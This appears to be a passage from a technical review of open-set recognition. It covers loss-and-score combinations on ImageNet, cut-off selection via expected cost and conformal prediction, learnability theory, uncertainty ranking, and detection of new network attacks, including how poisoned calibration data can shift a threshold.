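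The loss and the score add up because they improve different things. ARPL raises accuracy on the known classes by 0.8 to 1.4 points on the three protocols but, with GHOST as the score, changes AUROC by at most 0.1. GHOST raises AUROC but keeps the network's labels, so it cannot change accuracy. If an image's score had nothing to do with whether its label was right, the area under the OSCR curve would be exactly

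$$\text{area} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{AUROC}$$

When two factors are multiplied, small percentage gains in each nearly add. For example, raising one factor by 1% and the other by 5% raises the product by 6.05%. Correctly labelled images tend to have higher scores, so the real area is somewhat larger than the product, but small gains can still add in much the same way.

Known unknowns can break this pattern because they change the features that the scores rely on. On the hard protocol, PostMax adds 0.8 points to the ordinary network and 1.9 to the network with an extra class, but lowers Objectosphere's result by 1.2. Engineers who use known unknowns therefore have to test the loss and the score together. Those who train only on known classes can choose them separately, though the evidence for this is limited because ARPL was the only alternative to the softmax loss that used no known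 unknowns.

### Results at a single cut-off

The area under the OSCR curve averages over all cut-offs, but a working system uses only one. Van den Bergh and colleagues also tuned a cut-off on validation images for each combination of training method and score. They then measured open-set accuracy, a metric from Cruz and colleagues, weighted so that every test image counts equally. The table shows the best of the five scores for each training method.

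| Training | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, medium | ImageNet, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax loss | 87.5 | 80.0 | 79.1 |
| ARPL | 87.7 | 80.5 | 79.0 |
| Extra class | 89.0 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Outlier Exposure | 86.4 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| Objectosphere | 87.3 | 73.9 | 75.4 |

The extra class now leads by only 0.3 points on the hard protocol and trails the ordinary network on the medium one. It is still 3.1 points ahead by area on the medium protocol, so its tuned cut-off must suit the test images less well. The choice of score matters even more than before. On the hard protocol, the extra class reaches 79.4% with PostMax but only 70.7% with softmax. Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere fall well behind on both harder protocols.

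The ranking changes again for applications that can tolerate few false acceptances. If the system may accept only 1% of unseen images on the hard protocol, Objectosphere with plain softmax does best, but it still correctly labels and accepts only 26.6% of the known images and rejects or mislabels the rest. The extra class with GHOST reaches 25.4%, and the ordinary network reaches 21.4% with softmax and 17.7% with PostMax.

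### Boundary losses on images

None of these five training methods fits a closed boundary around each class, so the comparison does not directly test ADB. A literature search found no test of ADB itself on images. Three studies of related methods come closest, but none compares a learned radius with a good post-hoc score on the same well-trained network.

Lee, Yu and Yu (2020), in *Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection*, model each class as a spherical cloud of features and learn its centre and spread together with the network. An input's score depends on its distance to the nearest cloud, relative to that cloud's spread. The method had a higher AUROC than both the softmax score and the Mahalanobis distance on an ordinary network in 16 of 18 image comparisons. However, the unfamiliar images came from other datasets, so differences in photographic style may have made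 them easier to detect. The method also classified the known images more accurately, which, by Vaze and colleagues' argument, could explain part of its advantage.

Lee and colleagues also trained a simple network on handwritten digits, leaving out one digit at a time and feeding in each image as a list of pixels. AUROC averaged 88.7 for the spherical clouds and 73.6 for the softmax score across the ten digits. But the gap may be due to a weak ordinary classifier. Vaze and colleagues trained theirs better and reached 98.6 with the same score on the same kind of digits, although it had to reject four digits instead of one. In another comparison that included the digits, the version closest to ADB, which uses explicit balls with learned radii, rejected unseen classes less well than the clouds.

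*Improving Open-world Continual Learning under the Constraints of Scarce Labeled Data* compares post-hoc scores with a method that learns a radius for each class. After an initial set of classes with ample data, the method learned further classes from five photographs each. On birds, its AUROC was 69.7, compared with 61.3 for both softmax and the maximum logit. On MiniImageNet, a set of 100 everyday classes, its AUROC was 76.2, compared with 59.6 for the best post-hoc score.

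These margins are hard to attribute to the boundary. The method also adds learned vectors to the network's input, and without them its AUROC drops to 67.1 on birds and 70.6 on MiniImageNet. Some of the competing scores did suspiciously badly. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 37.2 on birds, so reversing it would have given 62.8, better than any other post-hoc score.

Yang and colleagues learn balls much like ADB's and test them on image classes withheld from training, so their experiment is the closest in design to those on text. With three known classes from CIFAR-10, their method's AUROC averaged 89.2, compared with 78.8 for the strongest competitor. But all the competitors also described classes by balls or distances, and none was an ordinary classifier with a threshold.

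## How should the rejection level be set without examples of unseen classes?

The best cut-off depends on the share of inputs that come from unseen classes, the weight given to each kind of error, and how far unseen inputs lie from the known classes. The bank can choose the weights and may be able to guess the share, but it can't measure the distances without examples of unseen classes. A method must therefore either assume something about the distances or control only the errors on known inputs.

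### The expected cost of a cut-off

Suppose the assistant accepts a message if its distance to the nearest centroid is at most $\theta$. Let $\pi$ be the share of messages from unseen classes, and let $F(\theta)$ and $G(\theta)$ be the fractions of known and unseen messages within that distance. A needless rejection costs $c_R$ and a false acceptance costs $c_A$. Leaving aside wrong labels among the accepted known messages, the expected cost per message is

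$$C(\theta) = (1-\pi)\,c_R\,\big[1-F(\theta)\big] + \pi\,c_A\,G(\theta)$$

Moving the cut-off slightly outwards admits a few more known messages, which lowers the cost, and a few more unseen ones, which raises it. If $f$ and $g$ are the densities of the two sets of distances, the two effects cancel when

$$\frac{f(\theta)}{g(\theta)} = \frac{\pi\,c_A}{(1-\pi)\,c_R}$$

The minimum is at a point where the ratio on the left falls below this value as $\theta$ grows. Held-out known messages can be used to estimate $f$, but no data are available to estimate $g$.

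To see how much this matters, suppose the distances of known messages follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and those of unseen messages have mean 3 and the same spread. The best cut-off is then

$$\theta^* = 2.5 - 0.25\,\ln\frac{\pi\,c_A}{(1-\pi)\,c_R}$$

The last column of the table weights a false acceptance four times as heavily as a needless rejection, while the other columns weight the two errors equally.

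| Unseen share | Best cut-off | Known messages rejected | Unseen messages accepted | Best cut-off at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.24 | 0.7% | 68% | 2.89 |
| 20% | 2.85 | 4.5% | 38% | 2.50 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 16% | 16% | 2.15 |

When unseen messages are rare, the bank does best to accept most of them, because a cut-off strict enough to stop them would reject too many ordinary requests. If 5% of messages are unseen, a cut-off of 3.24 makes about 40 errors per 1,000 messages and a cut-off of 2.50 makes 159. If 50% are unseen, the 3.24 cut-off makes 344 errors and the 2.50 cut-off still makes 159. Tuning on the known messages cannot reveal this change, because they are the same in both cases. The coverage tests on OOS showed the same dependence on the share of unseen messages in real data.

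The best cut-off also depends on the position of the unseen class. If that class's distances averaged 4, the best cut-off would be 3.0 when half of the messages are unseen. If the distances average 3 instead, the same cut-off accepts half of the unseen messages and produces 261 errors per 1,000 messages rather than 159.

### What stands in for the unseen inputs

Most methods put a substitute in the place of $g$, even if their papers do not describe it that way.

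| Method | Substitute for unseen inputs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open-space risk | An even spread over the feature space | Real inputs cluster |
| ADB | The class's own messages inside the boundary | Unseen inputs have no influence |
| CLAB, extreme value machine, one-vs-rest networks | Examples of other known classes | An unseen class may lie closer than any of them |
| EliDecide | Mixtures of known messages | An unseen class may not lie between known ones |
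| Outlier Exposure, extra class, tuned cut-offs | Known unknowns | Later inputs may not resemble them |

Volume gives a usable density only after someone chooses the size of the outer ball. With two features, equal costs and a share of 50%, an even spread over a ball of radius 10 puts the cut-off in the example at about 3.13. A radius of 100 moves it to 3.86, because the same number of unseen messages is spread more thinly. The first cut-off would accept 60% of the unseen messages that average 3, and the second would accept 96%.

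ADB departs further from the cost formula. If it weights messages outside the boundary by $a$ and those inside by $b$, its coverage is $a/(a+b)$, regardless of where the unseen messages lie. Some ratio of $a$ to $b$ would give the best cut-off, but finding that ratio requires already knowing the best cut-off.

Inputs from unseen classes are especially hard to reject when they lie close to a known class. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, report that many kinds of score threshold accept such inputs with high confidence, and that a stronger encoder can make the problem worse. Their method weighs evidence specific to the predicted class against evidence from the whole model of known data. It sets the balance from known samples alone, so it needs no examples of unseen classes, but the balance cannot adapt to where those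 classes lie.

### A guarantee for known inputs

A bank that cannot measure false acceptances can still limit needless rejections with a quantile rule. Suppose it keeps 99 known messages out of training, sorts their distances and sets the cut-off at the 95th smallest. A new known message adds a 100th distance. If the 100 distances are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new one is equally likely to have any rank. The assistant rejects the message only if its distance is among the five largest, so it rejects at most 5% of new known messages on average.

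This is a case of conformal prediction, which turns ranks into guarantees without assuming any particular distribution. In the form used by Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, applied here to distances $d_i$ from $n$ held-out messages, the new message gets the p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : d_i \ge d_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}$$

and the assistant rejects it if $p \le 0.05$. The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the new message itself.

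The 5% is an average over possible sets of held-out messages. With 99 held-out messages, the true rejection rate of a particular cut-off typically differs from 5% by about 2 percentage points, and with 999 by about 0.7. The guarantee also covers known messages as a whole, not each intent separately. If an intent has only 10 held-out messages, a separate 5% rule for it could never reject anything, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 9%.

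The guarantee does not cover unseen messages. In the Gaussian example, a cut-off of about 2.82 rejects 5% of known messages. It accepts 36% of unseen messages if their distances average 3, less than 1% if they average 4, and 95% if their distances are distributed like those of known messages.

Bounding the false acceptance rate requires an assumption about unseen inputs. *Beyond the Simplex* (2026) proves that, for one kind of classifier, this rate falls exponentially with the number of features if unseen inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. This is the even-spread assumption again, applied to directions, and questions about mortgages are unlikely to satisfy it.

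Even the guarantee for known inputs fails if conditions change after calibration. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, studied face searches in which the system must decide whether the person in a photograph is in its gallery. They chose a cut-off on good photographs to balance the rates of false acceptances and false rejections, then applied it to blurred and low-resolution ones. As quality fell, the system came to accept fewer than 2% of enrolled people, while still rejecting nearly everyone else. Recalibrating for each level of quality worked much better, but it requires labelled examples from conditions that nobody knows in advance.

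Pangelinan and colleagues instead run ten separately trained networks and accept a photograph only if all ten match it to the same person. On degraded photographs, this was 22.1 points more accurate on average than the fixed cut-off. The number of networks acts much like a threshold, although they present the rule as threshold-free. In a gallery with one image per person, going from two networks to ten raised the share of unenrolled people correctly rejected from 64.8% to 94.3% on good photographs. On the worst photographs, it cut the share of enrolled people accepted from 51.9% to 27.7%.

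### Conformal prediction with new classes

Conformal classifiers usually output a set of labels that should contain the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. Xie and colleagues prove that this coverage can fall short by as much as the probability that an input belongs to a new class. In their example, half of new inputs belong to new classes, so a method designed for 90% coverage achieves at most 50%.

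Their remedy is a placeholder label, the "joker", which stands for every class not yet seen. It normally stays in the set unless a test rules out a new class. The simplest test uses only the labels:

$$p = \frac{M_1 + 1}{n+1}$$

where $M_1$ is the number of classes with exactly one example among the $n$ labelled ones. The formula resembles the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next animal observed belongs to a new species. If 49 of 999 logged messages have an intent that no other message shares, $p$ is 0.05. A more sensitive version counts only those one-off messages that look at least as familiar as the new one.

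Unlike the rule with 99 distances, this test limits mistakes on new classes. The probability that an input belongs to a new class and the test rules this out is at most a level chosen beforehand. This probability is calculated over all inputs rather than only those from new classes, so if new classes make up 5% of inputs and the level is 5%, the test could miss every input from a new class without violating the guarantee.

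The method also requires new classes to keep arriving as they did in the labelled data. A random log of customer requests may meet this requirement, but the bank's training set does not, because it contains three intents that engineers chose, each with many examples. $M_1$ is therefore 0, so with 999 examples $p$ is 0.001 and the test treats a new intent as almost impossible. Xie and colleagues distinguish their setting from one in which some test inputs come from a different distribution.

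### When is rejection learnable?

More known examples might seem to solve the problem eventually. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, prove that they can under certain conditions. They minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{known}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{unseen}}$$

which has the same form as the expected cost above, with $\alpha$ as the weight on unseen classes. With $n$ known examples, an algorithm can come within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the lowest possible value, apart from a small tolerance set in advance. Four times as many examples therefore roughly halve the gap.

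The proof replaces the missing distribution with an even spread over the region that contains no known data. This works because the proof makes the strong assumption that some available classifier separates known from unseen inputs without error. The best rule is then to accept inputs where known data occur and reject them everywhere else, whatever the density of unseen inputs there. In the Gaussian example the two sets of distances overlap, so the density matters and the proof does not apply. Fang and colleagues list what happens without this assumption as an open problem.

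The algorithm they derived from the theory has a setting $\beta$ that controls the weight on the artificial unseen points. In their experiments with handwritten digits as the known classes, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.16 improved F1 when the unseen inputs were letters from other alphabets, but lowered it when they were noise. No value could be best for both, and an engineer with only the known digits could not tell which kind of input to expect.

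Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, show why overlap between known and unseen classes can prevent learning. They call the task learnable if some algorithm, given enough known examples, approaches the lowest possible risk for every combination of known and unseen distributions under consideration. An algorithm that trains only on known examples returns the same classifier whatever share of later inputs is unseen, and that classifier's risk changes linearly with the share. A single classifier can therefore match the lowest possible risk at every share only if the lowest possible risk also changes linearly.

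In the Gaussian example, the lowest number of errors does not change linearly with the share of messages from unseen classes. Per 1,000 messages, it is 0 when none are from unseen classes, about 40 when 5% are, 159 when 50% are, and 0 again when all are.

Even without overlap, the task is unlearnable if three conditions hold: the classifiers have limited complexity in a standard technical sense, they can accept infinitely many different inputs, and for every input, at least one of them rejects it. Ordinary fully connected networks meet these conditions when there are infinitely many possible inputs. For these networks, the task without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. That number is finite for digital images and for messages of limited length, but it is so large that the result offers little practical reassurance.

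The positive results depend on restricting which distributions may occur. If only finitely many known distributions are possible and the features are bounded, the task is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. This condition requires that, for each known distribution, one classifier be nearly the best at both labelling known inputs and rejecting every unseen distribution that may accompany it. Clear differences in both subject and style between known and unseen images can make this possible. Fang and colleagues conclude that one algorithm should not be expected to work everywhere.

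AUROC does not depend on the share of test examples that come from unseen classes, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for that measure. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of learnability that lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. Several negative results become positive under this definition, but the task can still be unlearnable even when seen and unseen classes do not overlap.

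### Scoring the different errors together

If some errors are unavoidable, the bank can at least send the most doubtful decisions to a person. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, rank decisions for this purpose. Their method, MPRisk, estimates the probability $P_0$ that an input is unseen and the probability $P_k$ of each known class. The score depends on what the system has already decided:

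$$u = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{FA}}\,P_0 + \lambda_{\text{ID}}\displaystyle\sum_{k \ne \hat k} P_k & \text{if it accepted the input as class } \hat k \\[6pt] \lambda_{\text{FR}}\,(1-P_0) + \lambda_{\text{NS}}\,P_0 N_0 & \text{if it rejected the input} \end{cases}$$

The weights apply to false acceptance, a wrong known label, false rejection and a penalty for vague rejections. The quantity $N_0$ is close to 1 if the input is too blurred or unclear to suggest any specific unseen identity. Such an input may be a poor example of a known class, so its rejection is worth checking.

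Suppose the assistant accepts a message as "lost card" with probabilities of 0.70 for that class, 0.10 for other known classes and 0.20 for unseen ones. It rejects another message with $P_0 = 0.60$. Without the penalty, and with the other weights set to 1, the scores are 0.30 and 0.40, so a person would check the rejection first. If a false acceptance counts four times as much, the scores are 0.90 and 0.40, so the person would check the accepted message first.

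The same probabilities could also set the cut-off through Chow's rule, a classical result in decision theory. Again leaving aside wrong labels, the rule would reject an input when $c_A P_0 > c_R(1-P_0)$. MPRisk, however, only ranks the system's decisions and does not change them. It also has to assume the missing distribution, taking half of all inputs to be unseen and their identities to be spread evenly over a sphere.

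Erlygin and colleagues tested MPRisk on nine image, audio and text datasets. They measured how much removing the most doubtful decisions improved the results, with 0 for random removal and 1 for perfect removal. On Larson and colleagues' intent data, at a false positive rate of 10%, MPRisk scored 0.71 with tuned weights but only 0.14 with equal ones. The tuning uses errors on validation data, including those on unseen classes, so the method needs stand-ins for these classes. The validation classes differ from the test classes, which makes the test fairer.

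A single score can hide a poor balance between errors. On questions from Yahoo Answers, nearly all errors were false rejections, so tuning favoured detecting them. MPRisk then detected false rejections with an AUROC of 0.90 but false acceptances with only 0.20, far worse than chance. An older method by two of the same researchers had a better overall score on this dataset, 0.77 compared with 0.66 for MPRisk. The tuning can also be unstable. MPRisk without the penalty on vague rejections has two reported results at the same setting on this dataset, 0.51 and 0.18.

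### New attacks in network traffic

In network intrusion detection, the known classes are normal traffic and recorded types of attack, and the unseen class is a new attack. False alarms are a serious problem because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million connections belong to a new attack. A cut-off that rejects 5% of known traffic raises about 50,000 false alarms and catches at most 100 attack connections. Lowering the rate to 0.01% reduces the false alarms to about 100, but a conformal cut-off at that level needs at least 9,999 held-out connections.

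Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, test a detector on three datasets of traffic from industrial control systems. The detector adds random noise to the weights of a trained network and measures how much the predictions change. If the change is small, it marks the connection as unseen. Two other classifiers then learn from these connections and look for more unseen ones.

Zhao and colleagues hide half of the classes from training but put a fifth of those classes' examples in the validation set. They use that set to choose the cut-off and three other settings separately for each dataset. The cut-offs are 13.0, 4.5 and 9.9, so a value chosen for one dataset may not suit another.

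This overstates the detector's performance because the validation set contains examples of the unseen classes, which are not available in practice. In the Gaussian example, tuning on the test's own unseen class gives a cut-off of 2.50, which accepts 16% of that class. Tuning on a different class that averages 4 gives a cut-off of 3.0, which accepts 50% of the test's unseen class. A fairer experiment would use some attack types for validation and different ones for the test.

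The exact cut-off may not explain much of the result. On the gas pipeline dataset (GAS), accuracy changed little for cut-offs between 4.1 and 4.9. But Zhao and colleagues measured this only over that narrow range and on the same validation set.

The detector has another advantage because its two later classifiers train on the test inputs. The table shows its accuracy with and without those classifiers, alongside the accuracy of two general methods.

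| Method | SCADA | GAS | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 72.27 | 74.50 | 63.94 |
| PostMax | 78.82 | 60.34 | 69.55 |
| Noise test only | 71.96 | 72.96 | 99.65 |
| Full detector | 99.96 | 95.27 | 99.66 |

On the first two datasets, the noise test alone does no better than OpenMax, and nearly all of the gain comes from learning on the test traffic. A working system could do the same only after collecting a batch of traffic that already contained the new attack, so this learning would not help it detect the attack's first connections.

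### When an adversary chooses the input

The expected cost treats unseen inputs as draws from a fixed distribution, even if nobody knows it. An attacker can choose inputs in response to the cut-off. If $m$ is the smallest distance at which an attack still works, and the attacker can find it, the cost becomes

$$C(\theta) = (1-\pi)\,c_R\,\big[1-F(\theta)\big] + \pi\,c_A\,[\,m \le \theta\,]$$

where the last bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Every attack gets through if the cut-off is at $m$ or beyond, and none does if it is below. An average false acceptance rate on recorded attacks no longer predicts the damage.

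Suppose the known distances are the same as before, both kinds of error count equally, and 5% of connections are attacks. Accepting everything then produces 50 errors per 1,000 connections. If attacks work only at distances of 3 or more, a cut-off just below 3 stops them all and causes about 22 false alarms. If they also work at a distance of 2, stopping them means rejecting half of the known traffic, or 475 connections per 1,000, so the operator would do better to accept everything.

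A closed boundary therefore helps only if no working attack can get inside it. Distance is measured in feature space, so an attacker may be able to give traffic that is still harmful features close to those of normal traffic. The attacks recorded in Zhao and colleagues' three datasets could not have been adapted to a detector from 2025, because the papers that introduced those datasets date from 2014 to 2019.

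The conformal guarantee for known traffic still holds as long as the attacker cannot influence that traffic or the calibration data. An attacker who can add records to the calibration data needs only a few to move the cut-off. If 5 of the 99 held-out connections are fakes at a very large distance, the cut-off, set at the 95th smallest distance, falls on one of the fakes, and the attacker can push it out as far as they like. A detector that keeps learning from live traffic gives the attacker a similar opportunity every time it retrains.
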